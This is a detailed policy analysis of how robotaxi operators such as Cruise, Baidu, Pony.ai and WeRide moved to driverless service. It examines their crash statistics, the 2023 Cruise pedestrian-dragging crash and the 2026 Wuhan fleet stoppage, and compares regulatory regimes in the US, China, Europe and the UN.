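Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, chose to start its first driverless service in San Francisco, where the streets are much busier than in Waymo's Phoenix suburbs. It had planned to begin driverless tests at the end of 2019 but postponed them to develop the safety technology further, Fleet Forward reported. The tests began about a year late, and rides with nobody in the front seats followed in November 2021. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian, and California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

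### From five test cars to paid rides

| Date | Step | What Cruise offered | What kind of evidence it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Permit to test five driverless cars | Over two million miles of city tests | An amount of testing |
| December 2020 | First run with an empty driver's seat | A video | One chosen trip |
| June 2021 | Permit for free driverless rides | A passenger safety plan | A description of procedures |
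| June 2022 | Permit for paid driverless rides | A further passenger safety plan | A description of procedures |
| November 2022 | Safety report | 500,000 driverless miles "without any major incidents" | Mileage and a general claim |
| 2023 | Record of the first million driverless miles | 36 collisions, compared with human drivers | A measured result |

California's DMV issued the first of these permits on 15 October 2020. Applicants had to monitor their vehicles continuously, carry $5 million of insurance and certify that the vehicles could operate without a driver, according to an SFCTA memo (2020). None of these conditions sets a maximum crash rate, and the company itself certifies that its vehicles can operate without a driver.

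Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, pointed to the two million test miles. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate would have been more than 100 times the rate for human drivers. Safety drivers had also been there to prevent crashes.

The December video showed a night-time trip through a residential neighbourhood, and Axios noted that the car met no other moving cars. An operator with a stop button sat in the passenger seat. Ammann said that driving in the city was about 40 times as complex as in a typical suburb, but this trip included very little of that complexity.

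The state's utilities commission admitted Cruise to its driverless pilot on 4 June 2021. CPUC (2021) required a passenger safety plan and quarterly reports, and did not allow fares. Cruise began driverless rides in November 2021, with its own staff as the first passengers, and opened free rides to the public early in 2022. Cruise later said that its first million driverless miles took fifteen months, up to February 2023, which fits the November start. However, its lawyers' report on the 2023 crash dates the service from September 2021.

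When Cruise applied on 5 November 2021 for permission to charge fares, it had very little experience of carrying passengers without a driver. The CPUC's rules required it to attest that at least one representative vehicle had operated on California roads for 30 days after the DMV approved deployment, but set no minimum mileage. An alliance of San Francisco taxi workers asked the CPUC to withhold the permit until more driverless data existed, and the CPUC replied that its rules gave it no basis to do so.

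The passenger safety plan described how riders would identify their car, contact staff and get out safely. These procedures are useful, but they don't show how often the car would hit something. In June 2022, the commission approved paid rides for a small, low-speed overnight service. Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, called the vote "a giant leap for our mission", according to Fortune (2022).

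The safety report that followed in November was also mostly about process. It ranked faults by how much driving ability the car had left. A minor fault could wait until the end of the shift, while the loss of the main driving system would make the car brake to a stop in its lane. The same week, Cruise announced 500,000 driverless miles "without any major incidents". At the rate in RAND's 2016 study, human drivers would have about one reported crash of any kind over that distance, so most of them would also complete it without a major incident.

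### The city's objections

San Francisco's transport agencies and its disability office asked the commission to investigate further before approving paid rides. They objected that Cruise's cars stopped in traffic lanes to pick people up, which they considered dangerous and illegal. Cruise replied that its cars were commercial vehicles, which California law allows to stop away from the kerb when "reasonably necessary" for loading. The commission acknowledged the danger but had no data on how large it was.

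The city also complained that police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, that the service left out poorer districts, and that it had no cars for wheelchair users. Cruise said that the commission had never required a particular service area or wheelchair access for the permit, and the commission agreed.

The city was also concerned about whether the cars could respond correctly to traffic officers and emergency vehicles. Cruise answered that this was a matter for the DMV and outside the commission's review. The answer was legally sound, since the DMV licenses the technology, but it gave the city no evidence that the cars could do these things.

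According to Smart Cities Dive, complaints about stranded and erratic Cruise cars, including interference with emergency vehicles, began almost as soon as paid service did. Simulated crashes would not reveal most of these problems. A company could have tested for them before launch by staging fire scenes on a closed course and counting how often the car blocked the crew.

Fortune (2023) reported that in April 2023 both Cruise and Waymo were seeking approval to carry passengers around the clock throughout the city. The commission approved the expansion on 10 August despite the incidents, and the decision caused a public outcry.

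### The first million miles

Cruise's strongest evidence came after the launch, when it reported 36 collisions in its first million driverless miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco. One caused a reported injury. The Cruise car was turning left when another car went straight from a turn-only lane at more than 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The police blamed the other driver, but Cruise recalled its software to make its cars drive more defensively.

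To compare this record with human driving, Cruise commissioned a benchmark from research institutes at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech. They recorded ride-hail drivers over 5.6 million miles in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) gives two good reasons for a local benchmark: the study covered the same kind of streets on which Cruise first planned to operate, and national data would have missed the many crashes that nobody reports to the police.

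| Type of collision | Human rate per million miles | Cruise's claimed reduction | Cruise collisions this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | 65% | 23 |
| Driver or car mainly responsible | 32.45 | 94% | 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 74% | 3 |

The human rates come from Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* and the reductions from PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. The last column, calculated from the other two, suggests that Cruise left about 13 of its 36 collisions out of the comparison. Cruise said it included only collisions that the equipment in the human drivers' cars would also have detected. This is fair, since Cruise's sensors could register the tap of a hand, but Cruise decided which collisions qualified. With all 36 included, the reduction would be 45%.

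A more serious problem with the injury comparison is that crashes were counted differently for Cruise and for human drivers. The benchmark treated every human driver's crash with a pedestrian or cyclist as carrying a meaningful risk of injury. Five of Cruise's collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or similar road users, yet the claimed reduction is consistent with only three risky collisions in total. Cruise had some reason to exclude the five, since it said that in each one the other person had touched a stationary car and nobody reported an injury. Under the benchmark's rule, though, it would have had at least six risky collisions, including the left-turn crash. The reduction would then be about half, and the 95% upper limit on Cruise's rate, 11.8 per million miles, would be level with the human rate.

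For the middle row, Cruise assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes, but it assessed responsibility for each of its own collisions individually.

The human rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles is also open to question. It is higher than the rate for either the Michigan fleet (36.2) or the Virginia Tech fleet (50.5) because Cruise's statistical model included an estimate of the crashes each institute had missed. Suppose two observers each record ten crashes in the same cars, and five appear on both lists. Each observer seems to have caught half of the crashes, so the estimated total is 20. But if three more crashes are on both lists and nobody matched the records, the true overlap is eight and the estimate falls to 12.5. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, criticise the benchmark for possible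 double counting of this kind. They also note that ride-hail drivers are younger than average and drive longer hours, which makes them easier to beat.

Their own study, which the DMV funded, used crash reports from Uber drivers in San Francisco as the human benchmark and reached a very different result:

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
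| Several companies, with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

By these figures, driverless Cruise cars crashed about four times as often as Uber drivers. This probably overstates the difference, because Uber drivers don't report every scrape, while federal rules require robotaxi companies to report all crashes. Chen and Shladover also seem to count all of Cruise's driverless crashes in the city but only 727,000 of its miles up to August 2023, although Cruise had driven a million by February. On the other hand, Cruise drove mostly at night, when traffic is lighter.

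Waymo is a better comparison, because the same federal reporting rule applied to it. Cruise itself counted 36 collisions in a million miles, about two and a half times Waymo's 14 in nearly the same distance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though the two fleets may have driven on different streets and at different hours. Marginal Revolution's *Driverless Cars May Already Be Safer Than Human Drivers* (2023) quotes a count by the journalist Timothy Lee, who found 102 crashes in roughly 6 million driverless miles for Waymo and Cruise combined. That is 17 per million, but a combined rate can hide a large difference between the two companies.

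The million miles also cover many versions of the software, because Cruise had made fourteen major releases since its first driverless ride, or about one for every 70,000 miles. Cruise drove half of the million miles after November 2022, so the record is better evidence about the software of early 2023 than about the version that first drove without anyone in front.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

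At about 9:30 p.m., a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light in central San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against the signal stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise. Its analysis is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

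| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 seconds | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 seconds | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, begins to steer and brake |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.8 seconds | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
| +5.8 seconds | A mismatch in wheel speeds makes the system order an immediate stop |
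| +8.8 seconds | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on, after reaching 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. People need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, before they even begin to brake, while a computer can react faster. Exponent calculated that the car would not have hit her if the system had commanded braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, or about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan struck her. The software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan and predicted that their paths might meet. But it did not account for how a collision in the next lane could affect its own lane, and the car sped up slightly. Exponent lists this failure to anticipate as a contributing factor, though it doubts that the car could have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision.

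The dragging was a separate failure. After a collision, Cruise's software responded partly according to what the car had hit and where. Just before the impact, the collision system's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the system lost track of her position. It incorrectly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

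The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the position and the car kept driving. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs the whole time, and the system detected them briefly but did not identify them as a person. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

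According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on. A safety driver could therefore probably have prevented the dragging, even if not the first impact. Remote staff had less than nine seconds to intervene. Cruise's interview notes record that one of them saw and heard the impact and another saw the car already pulling over, but Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

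### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, before the company met the DMV and the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff intended to play a full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings that day, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. NHTSA received the full video within hours, and the city's police, fire and transport departments saw it and discussed the dragging with Cruise that day. Journalists got only a clip that ended before the Cruise car reached the pedestrian.

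The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that the DMV had learned of it from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but no proof of deliberate deception. But Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it did not interview the regulators, so its account of what officials saw relies largely on Cruise's staff.

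Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reported that Cruise paid the pedestrian roughly $10 million and that GM closed the company in December 2024.

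### Back to the decision of 2021

The crash came almost two years after Cruise first sent out cars with nobody in the front seats. Cruise had changed the software many times since then, and the 2021 version may not have made the same mistakes. A single crash is also weak evidence of an average crash rate. Quinn Emanuel describes this as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of Cruise's driving, with and without safety drivers.

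But Cruise could have foreseen the danger without driving millions of miles, because any car that moves off by itself after a collision may have someone underneath it. Cruise had a reason for the manoeuvre, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but on a 25 mph street this is usually a smaller danger than driving over a person. Engineers could have required the car to stay still after hitting anything other than a vehicle until someone had checked the scene.

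Supervised driving was also unlikely to expose the fault, because a safety driver would normally take over after a collision and keep the car where it was. Cruise's two million test miles therefore probably included few cases, if any, in which the software alone controlled what the car did next.

Cruise could have tested how the car moved with a person trapped under it by using a dummy under the front bumper on a closed course. It had written rules for movement after an impact, but the public record doesn't show whether it tested them in that situation. Exponent and Quinn Emanuel both left Cruise's wider safety processes out of their reviews, and most of the detail on how the car responded to collisions is redacted in the published version of Exponent's analysis.

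It is equally hard to tell whether evidence decided the 2021 date. The postponement from 2019 suggests that Cruise would miss a target when it thought the technology wasn't ready. In its annual report for 2022, GM called safety "the gating metric" but also said that Cruise aimed to launch its services "as soon as possible", and a large payment from the investor SoftBank depended on a commercial launch. Cruise had the raw data for its human benchmark by 2018, three years before it carried its first driverless passengers. It could have used that data to publish a maximum crash rate in advance, but it published the benchmark only in 2023, when it already had a million driverless miles to compare with the benchmark.

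## Baidu and other Chinese operators

In China, city authorities decide when a company may remove the safety driver, and they usually have that person move from seat to seat before leaving the car. Baidu, which runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go, went through these stages in Beijing in 2021 and 2022. It removed the operator from the car in Wuhan and Chongqing while Beijing still required one. By early 2026, Baidu reportedly had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan. Then at least 100 of them stopped in traffic on the same evening, and the authorities halted new permits nationwide.

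### From the driver's seat to an empty car

Beijing opened its roads to driverless tests in October 2021. CarNewsChina's *Beijing opened 1,000 km of driverless test roads* (2022) lists three stages, in which the operator moves from the front passenger seat to the back seat and then to a remote desk. A "driverless" permit in China may therefore mean only that the driver's seat is empty.

Beijing set the conditions in its 2020 rules for road tests, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*.

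| Step | Distance required first | Record required |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tests on public roads | 5,000 km on a closed course | A pass in the course's tests |
| Tests with the operator in another seat or at a remote desk, in up to five cars | More than 30,000 km on public roads | No at-fault crash, loss of control or serious breach of the rules |
| The same tests in more than five cars | More than 40,000 km of such tests | No at-fault crash or loss of control |

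For tests with the passenger seat empty, the rules require remote supervision but set no separate distance. Each car must have a remote operator who supervises only that car, has practised remote control for 50 hours and can take over at once. The company must also check the mobile signal before and during every test. Under the strict definition, even a test with nobody in the car is not driverless, because the remote operator is expected to take over.

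The required distances are short. At the US rates in RAND's 2016 study, a system with ten times the human crash rate would have a 70% chance of driving 30,000 km (about 18,600 miles) without a reported crash, even without an operator's help. In Beijing the operator helps, and a crash counts only if the company broke the test rules or if its car or operator was mainly to blame. Five cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 50 days to cover the 40,000 km needed for a larger fleet.

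Mileage is only part of the review. A panel of experts assesses each application, and every three months the company submits recordings of each takeover, from 90 seconds before it to 30 seconds after. Officials could use these to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not taken over, as Waymo did with its Phoenix data. The rules set no maximum number of takeovers.

Beijing requires a company to stop testing and apply again after a major change to the hardware, software architecture, control strategy or fallback. This partly addresses the objection that miles driven with old software are weak evidence of how new software will perform, but how well it does so depends heavily on which updates officials regard as major.

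### Baidu's permits in 2022

On 28 April 2022 Beijing issued permits for 14 cars to carry the public with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Global Times' *Beijing further tests driverless ride-hailing services* (2022). China Electronics News (2022) reported that ten belonged to Baidu, which planned to add 30 more. The other four belonged to Pony.ai, a developer that operates in China and California. In July Beijing let both companies charge fares. An operator stayed in the car under both permits.

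Baidu made its public case in April by describing three layers of protection: the car's own software, backup monitoring and remote driving. China Electronics News also listed conditions in which the two companies could test, including unprotected left turns, roadworks, dust and rain, but gave no crash or takeover rate.

In August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for rides with no employee in the car, which Beijing did not yet allow. Each city allowed five cars, only in the daytime, in an area of 13 square kilometres in Wuhan and 30 in Chongqing. Baidu may have chosen these cities because their streets were easier or because their officials were more willing, but the public record doesn't show which.

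Chongqing issued its detailed trial rules for testing and operating such cars on 30 September 2022, almost two months after the rides began. These rules, the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology's *重庆市智能网联汽车道路测试与应用实施细则（试行）* (2022), build on a more general city regulation that already applied to Baidu. The city evidently did not think it had to finish the detailed rules first.

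Wuhan's fleet grew about two-hundredfold in less than four years. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, reported more than 1,000 fully driverless cars there in spring 2026. That number is uncertain, because *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, said Apollo Go had only "hundreds of vehicles" across more than a dozen cities.

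### AutoX, Pony.ai and WeRide

AutoX, a start-up backed by Alibaba, began testing cars with no one aboard before Baidu did, starting in Shenzhen in December 2020. It publicised the move with video of the cars, as Cruise did in San Francisco, and opened the service to the public the next month. Shenzhen's transport, planning, industry and police authorities did not issue joint rules for tests and trial services until October 2022, according to the Shenzhen Municipal Transportation Bureau's *《深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）》的编制说明*, a note on a later revision.

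Pony.ai claimed 200,000 km of driverless testing by April 2022. Here too, "driverless" meant that the driver's seat was empty, so an operator may have been elsewhere in the car. Human drivers would have about 0.2 reported crashes over that distance at RAND's rates, so even a record with no crashes would have been little evidence of safety.

WeRide, another Chinese robotaxi company, told Reuters in April 2026 that its services in China covered more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Like Pony.ai's mileage, this figure measures the size of the operation rather than how safely the cars drive.

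Some of these companies have since had to satisfy regulators outside China. WeRide began driverless commercial rides with Uber in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. Apollo Go also runs a fully driverless service there with a local partner, AutoGo, and received Dubai's first permit for fully driverless tests, Singh reported. In London, Apollo Go began road tests only in July 2026, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026).

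A foreign approval is useful as a second opinion if the authority tested the cars itself, but it adds little if the authority relied mainly on the company's mileage in China. The two Gulf permits are hard to assess because the companies announced them without giving the results behind them. A foreign authority can also reach a different verdict, as California did when it suspended Pony.ai's driverless test permit after a crash in 2021.

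### The stoppage in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure". Videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stationary robotaxis from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

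By late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the news site iFeng, attributes the stoppage, without giving a source, to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, after which each car carried out its fallback and stopped where it was. It also reports that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the back brought help.

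If that explanation is right, each car did roughly what its designers intended. The danger appears only when many cars lose the same connection on busy ring roads, so a trial with five cars can't reveal it. A rule that relies on remote operators also makes the connection part of the safety system, because every affected car loses its operator at once when the connection fails.

A draft mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, would require a car to respond sensibly by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to iFeng. That is close to what Waymo and Aurora say their systems already do.

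In response, three national agencies met city officials in April and told local governments to review their programmes. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, regulators stopped issuing new licences, so companies could not add cars, start test projects or enter new cities. Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended, while Pony.ai and WeRide said their services continued as normal.

The review ended in late June, and China gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go cars reappeared in Wuhan from early July, some with safety drivers, although iFeng reported on 9 July that most of the fleet was still parked under covers. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to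 VW and Xpeng* (2026).

### Who can see the crash record

Beijing's 2020 rules require each test car to send the city's authorised body live data on its position and speed, the objects it detects, and any commands from an operator outside the driver's seat, along with video from outside and inside the car. After a crash, the company has 24 hours to hand over the recorded data and ten days to file a report. It must later submit an analysis of the cause. A draft revision of Shanghai's rules, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, would similarly have a city platform collect and monitor test data.

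The public sees much less. Beijing's rules require officials to announce revoked approvals and name companies that break the rules, but not to publish crash reports. In the United States, Chen and Shladover could use federal and state reports to calculate separate crash rates for Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. There seems to be no similar independent study of Baidu, Pony.ai or WeRide.

The remaining evidence is mostly press coverage. A Pony.ai car caught fire on a Beijing road in May 2025, and an Apollo Go car with a passenger aboard fell into a construction pit in Chongqing that August. The AI Incident Database's entity page for Baidu lists the Wuhan stoppage and an alleged collision with a pedestrian. Such lists can't be used to calculate a crash rate because nobody knows how many crashes the press missed.

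Baidu has reported enough mileage to test whether its cars crash less often than human drivers, but the number of crashes is missing. It had reported more than 140 million km without a safety operator by October 2025, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, and more than 190 million km by April 2026. The later figure is about 118 million miles, more than RAND's method requires to show a 20% improvement on the human rate of reported crashes.

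### Cities as promoters and judges

Defenders of staged permits can point out that a Chinese company cannot decide for itself that it is ready. It has to pass a test, start with a few cars and accept live monitoring. The authorities can also stop it, as they did with Baidu in Wuhan. A draft guideline from the Shenzhen Municipal Transportation Bureau, *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用开放道路技术指引（试行）（征求意见稿）*, would make the stages more precise. It grades roads by complexity and sets conditions for moving from simpler to harder ones, preferably using measurements that a monitoring platform collects automatically.

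The opposing view is that the cities want the industry too much to judge it strictly, and their own documents support this. In 2021, *《北京市智能网联汽车政策先行区总体实施方案》解读*, the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's official explanation of the city's new test zone, described industrial competition as mainly a contest in regulatory innovation and noted that the United States already allowed paid robotaxi rides. Shenzhen's transport bureau called cars with nobody inside a focus of competition between localities. It counted more than 710 permits for such cars nationwide by 2024 and cited progress in Beijing, Guangzhou and Wuhan as a reason to revise its own rules.

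In some places, the office responsible for local industry also reviews safety. Under the draft rules of Shenzhen's Longhua District government, *深圳市龙华区智能网联汽车商业化运营试点管理办法（试行）（征求意见稿）*, the local industry bureau would lead the programme, accept applications and review companies' safety declarations. The transport authority and the traffic police would sit in the same working group, which provides some check. Under Beijing's 2020 rules, the transport commission leads.

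The 2026 freeze is the best evidence that national authorities can overrule an ambitious city, but it is weaker evidence that regulators used safety data to set the dates. Regulators had also frozen permits in late 2024, to calm Wuhan residents who feared for taxi drivers' jobs. They lifted the 2026 freeze without publishing the cause of the stoppage, and by late July Shenzhen had already lowered its barriers to entry and was exploring whether to open the whole city to robotaxis.

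The staged permits probably limited the harm that Baidu's first driverless cars could do, since they allowed only ten cars on a few selected streets. They did less to make Baidu prove that it was ready, because the published distances were short and Baidu could turn to Wuhan and Chongqing while Beijing still required an operator in the car. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials privately demanded stronger evidence before they let Baidu's driverless fleet in Wuhan grow from five cars to a thousand.

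## Company self-certification and approval by regulators

Waymo did not need permission to remove the safety drivers from its Arizona vans in October 2017. In California, its home state, driverless tests did not become legal until April 2018. A company that wants to remove the driver can therefore look for a place where it can decide for itself, much as Baidu went to Wuhan and Chongqing while Beijing still required an operator in the car.

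Under self-certification, the company declares that its vehicle meets the requirements, and no authority reviews the evidence first. Under prior approval, an official has to agree before the vehicle can operate. The table shows the main regimes as of December 2026.

| Regime | Who decides | What the company supplies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The company | A written statement | In force since March 2018 |
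| Texas | The company certifies, the state authorises | Declarations about the vehicle | Mandatory since 28 May 2026 |
| California | The DMV, and the utilities commission for passenger services | Test mileage, a safety case and safety plans | Revised DMV rules adopted in April 2026, some phased in later |
| US federal law | The company | Certification that the vehicle's equipment meets federal standards | In force, with revisions under way |
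| Germany | The federal vehicle authority and the regional authorities | Technical documents and a safety concept | In force since July 2021 |
| European Union | A national approval authority | Documents, test results and access for audits | In force since 2022 |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Act passed in 2024, main scheme planned for 2027 |
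| UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority | A safety case and an audited safety management system | Not in force before late January 2027 |

### Promises to the state in Arizona and Texas

In 2017 Arizona was still working under an executive order of August 2015, which told state agencies to support self-driving tests. A company needed ordinary registration and insurance, but no permit. On 1 March 2018 Governor Doug Ducey issued a second order, which requires a written statement before a company operates a vehicle with nobody at the wheel. The company has to confirm to the state's transport department that the vehicle:

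- meets federal safety standards or has an exemption from them
- will reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails
- can obey Arizona's traffic laws, with the company liable for any tickets
- has the necessary title, registration and insurance.

The order does not require a crash rate, a test result or a minimum mileage, so officials learn what the company promises but not its reasons for believing it. They can still act afterwards, as Ducey did when he suspended Uber's tests eight days after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg.

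Texas also allowed driverless vehicles without prior authorisation under a 2017 law, so Tesla could decide for itself to begin public rides without observers in Austin in January 2026. By then, Waymo's Austin service had attracted dozens of complaints about stalling, speeding and crashing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles*. Since 28 May 2026, commercial operators have needed authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

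The new Texas requirements closely resemble Arizona's but add a recording device. Companies must also give the state their plans for dealing with police and fire crews. More significantly, Texas can now suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public.

Tesla Mag, an enthusiast website, reports in *Tesla autorisé à opérer des robotaxis sans conducteur au Texas* (2026) that Tesla certified its software as Level 4 without outside validation and did not explain how it reached that conclusion. Tesla had 42 vehicles in its Texas fleet, according to state figures published on the day the requirement took effect. Officials therefore know who operates driverless vehicles in Texas and how many, which they did not need to know before, but companies don't have to submit evidence of how well the vehicles drive.

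### California's two agencies

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from the DMV to drive and from the utilities commission to carry passengers. The DMV has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The commission, which focuses on passengers, authorizes pilots and full deployment separately, each with or without a safety driver.

Under the California DMV's 2018 rules, a company needed approval before deployment. It had to certify that its vehicles would obey traffic law and stay within their operational design domain, and that it was satisfied from its own tests that they were safe. It also had to submit a summary of those tests. Officials could ask questions, but the rules didn't require them to test the vehicles themselves and didn't set a crash rate that would lead to a refusal. The DMV's approval therefore relied in large part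 on the company's own certification.

The DMV replaced these rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must now submit a safety case and complete a minimum mileage at each stage. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the utilities commission's requirements did not change.

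Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover the 50,000 supervised miles required for light vehicles in 50 days. Even with no reported crashes, the 95% upper confidence limit on their crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 30 times the human rate in RAND's 2016 study. That record would also leave out crashes that the safety drivers prevented. Heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles, including 100,000 in California, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. If they had no reported crashes over that distance, the limit would be about three times the human rate. The mileage requirement can screen out a company that has hardly tested, but the decision to remove the driver still has to rest on the safety case.

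The revised rules give officials more to work with after the launch:

- Police can send a company a notice when its vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the company has to inform the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if people were in danger.
- Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*.
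- The DMV can impose specific restrictions, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

Specific restrictions are useful because a regulator that can only shut a company down may hesitate to act. When the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, it left the rest of the service running.

The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, sued the DMV in August 2026, challenging the part of the rules that covers heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Days later, the DMV issued its first truck test permits to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

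### Approval in Germany, the EU and Britain

Germany's 2021 law splits approval between federal and regional authorities. The federal vehicle authority, the KBA, approves the vehicle based on technical documents and can examine it or have experts do so. The responsible authority in each region then approves the roads, which are part of the operational design domain. The law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, so the job is closer to remote assistance than to remote driving.

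EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how national authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The authority audits the company's safety management and checks its claims with tests on a track and on public roads. As adopted, the regulation limited approvals to small series, which for cars means 1,500 of each type a year.

The regulation also gives an indicative acceptable rate for a market launch of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Most regimes avoid giving a number. At an average of 25 mph, the rate equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate in 2013. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence. Authorities have to judge the simulations and engineering arguments behind the company's estimate, because they can't check it with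 a test drive.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the transport secretary responsible for authorising vehicles. The government must set safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and operators of vehicles with nobody in charge aboard need a licence. The government planned to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027 and to start a separate permit scheme for passenger services in spring 2026. For a taxi-like service, the local taxi licensing authority must also consent to the permit.

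### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted common rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor their vehicles after launch. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the systems must drive at least as well as a competent human.

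Regulation 185 applies to countries in a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, which matches the forecast by a UN official in AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was wrong for this regulation. Once it is in force, the EU can use it in its own approval system, either as a requirement or as an alternative to EU law, under the arrangement that the European Commission (2025) describes.

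Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. A company therefore doesn't have to repeat the process in every country, but the least demanding authority could determine which vehicles can drive in the others. The United States, Canada and China adopted the same requirements under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, so an approval in Germany would not allow a vehicle to operate in Texas.

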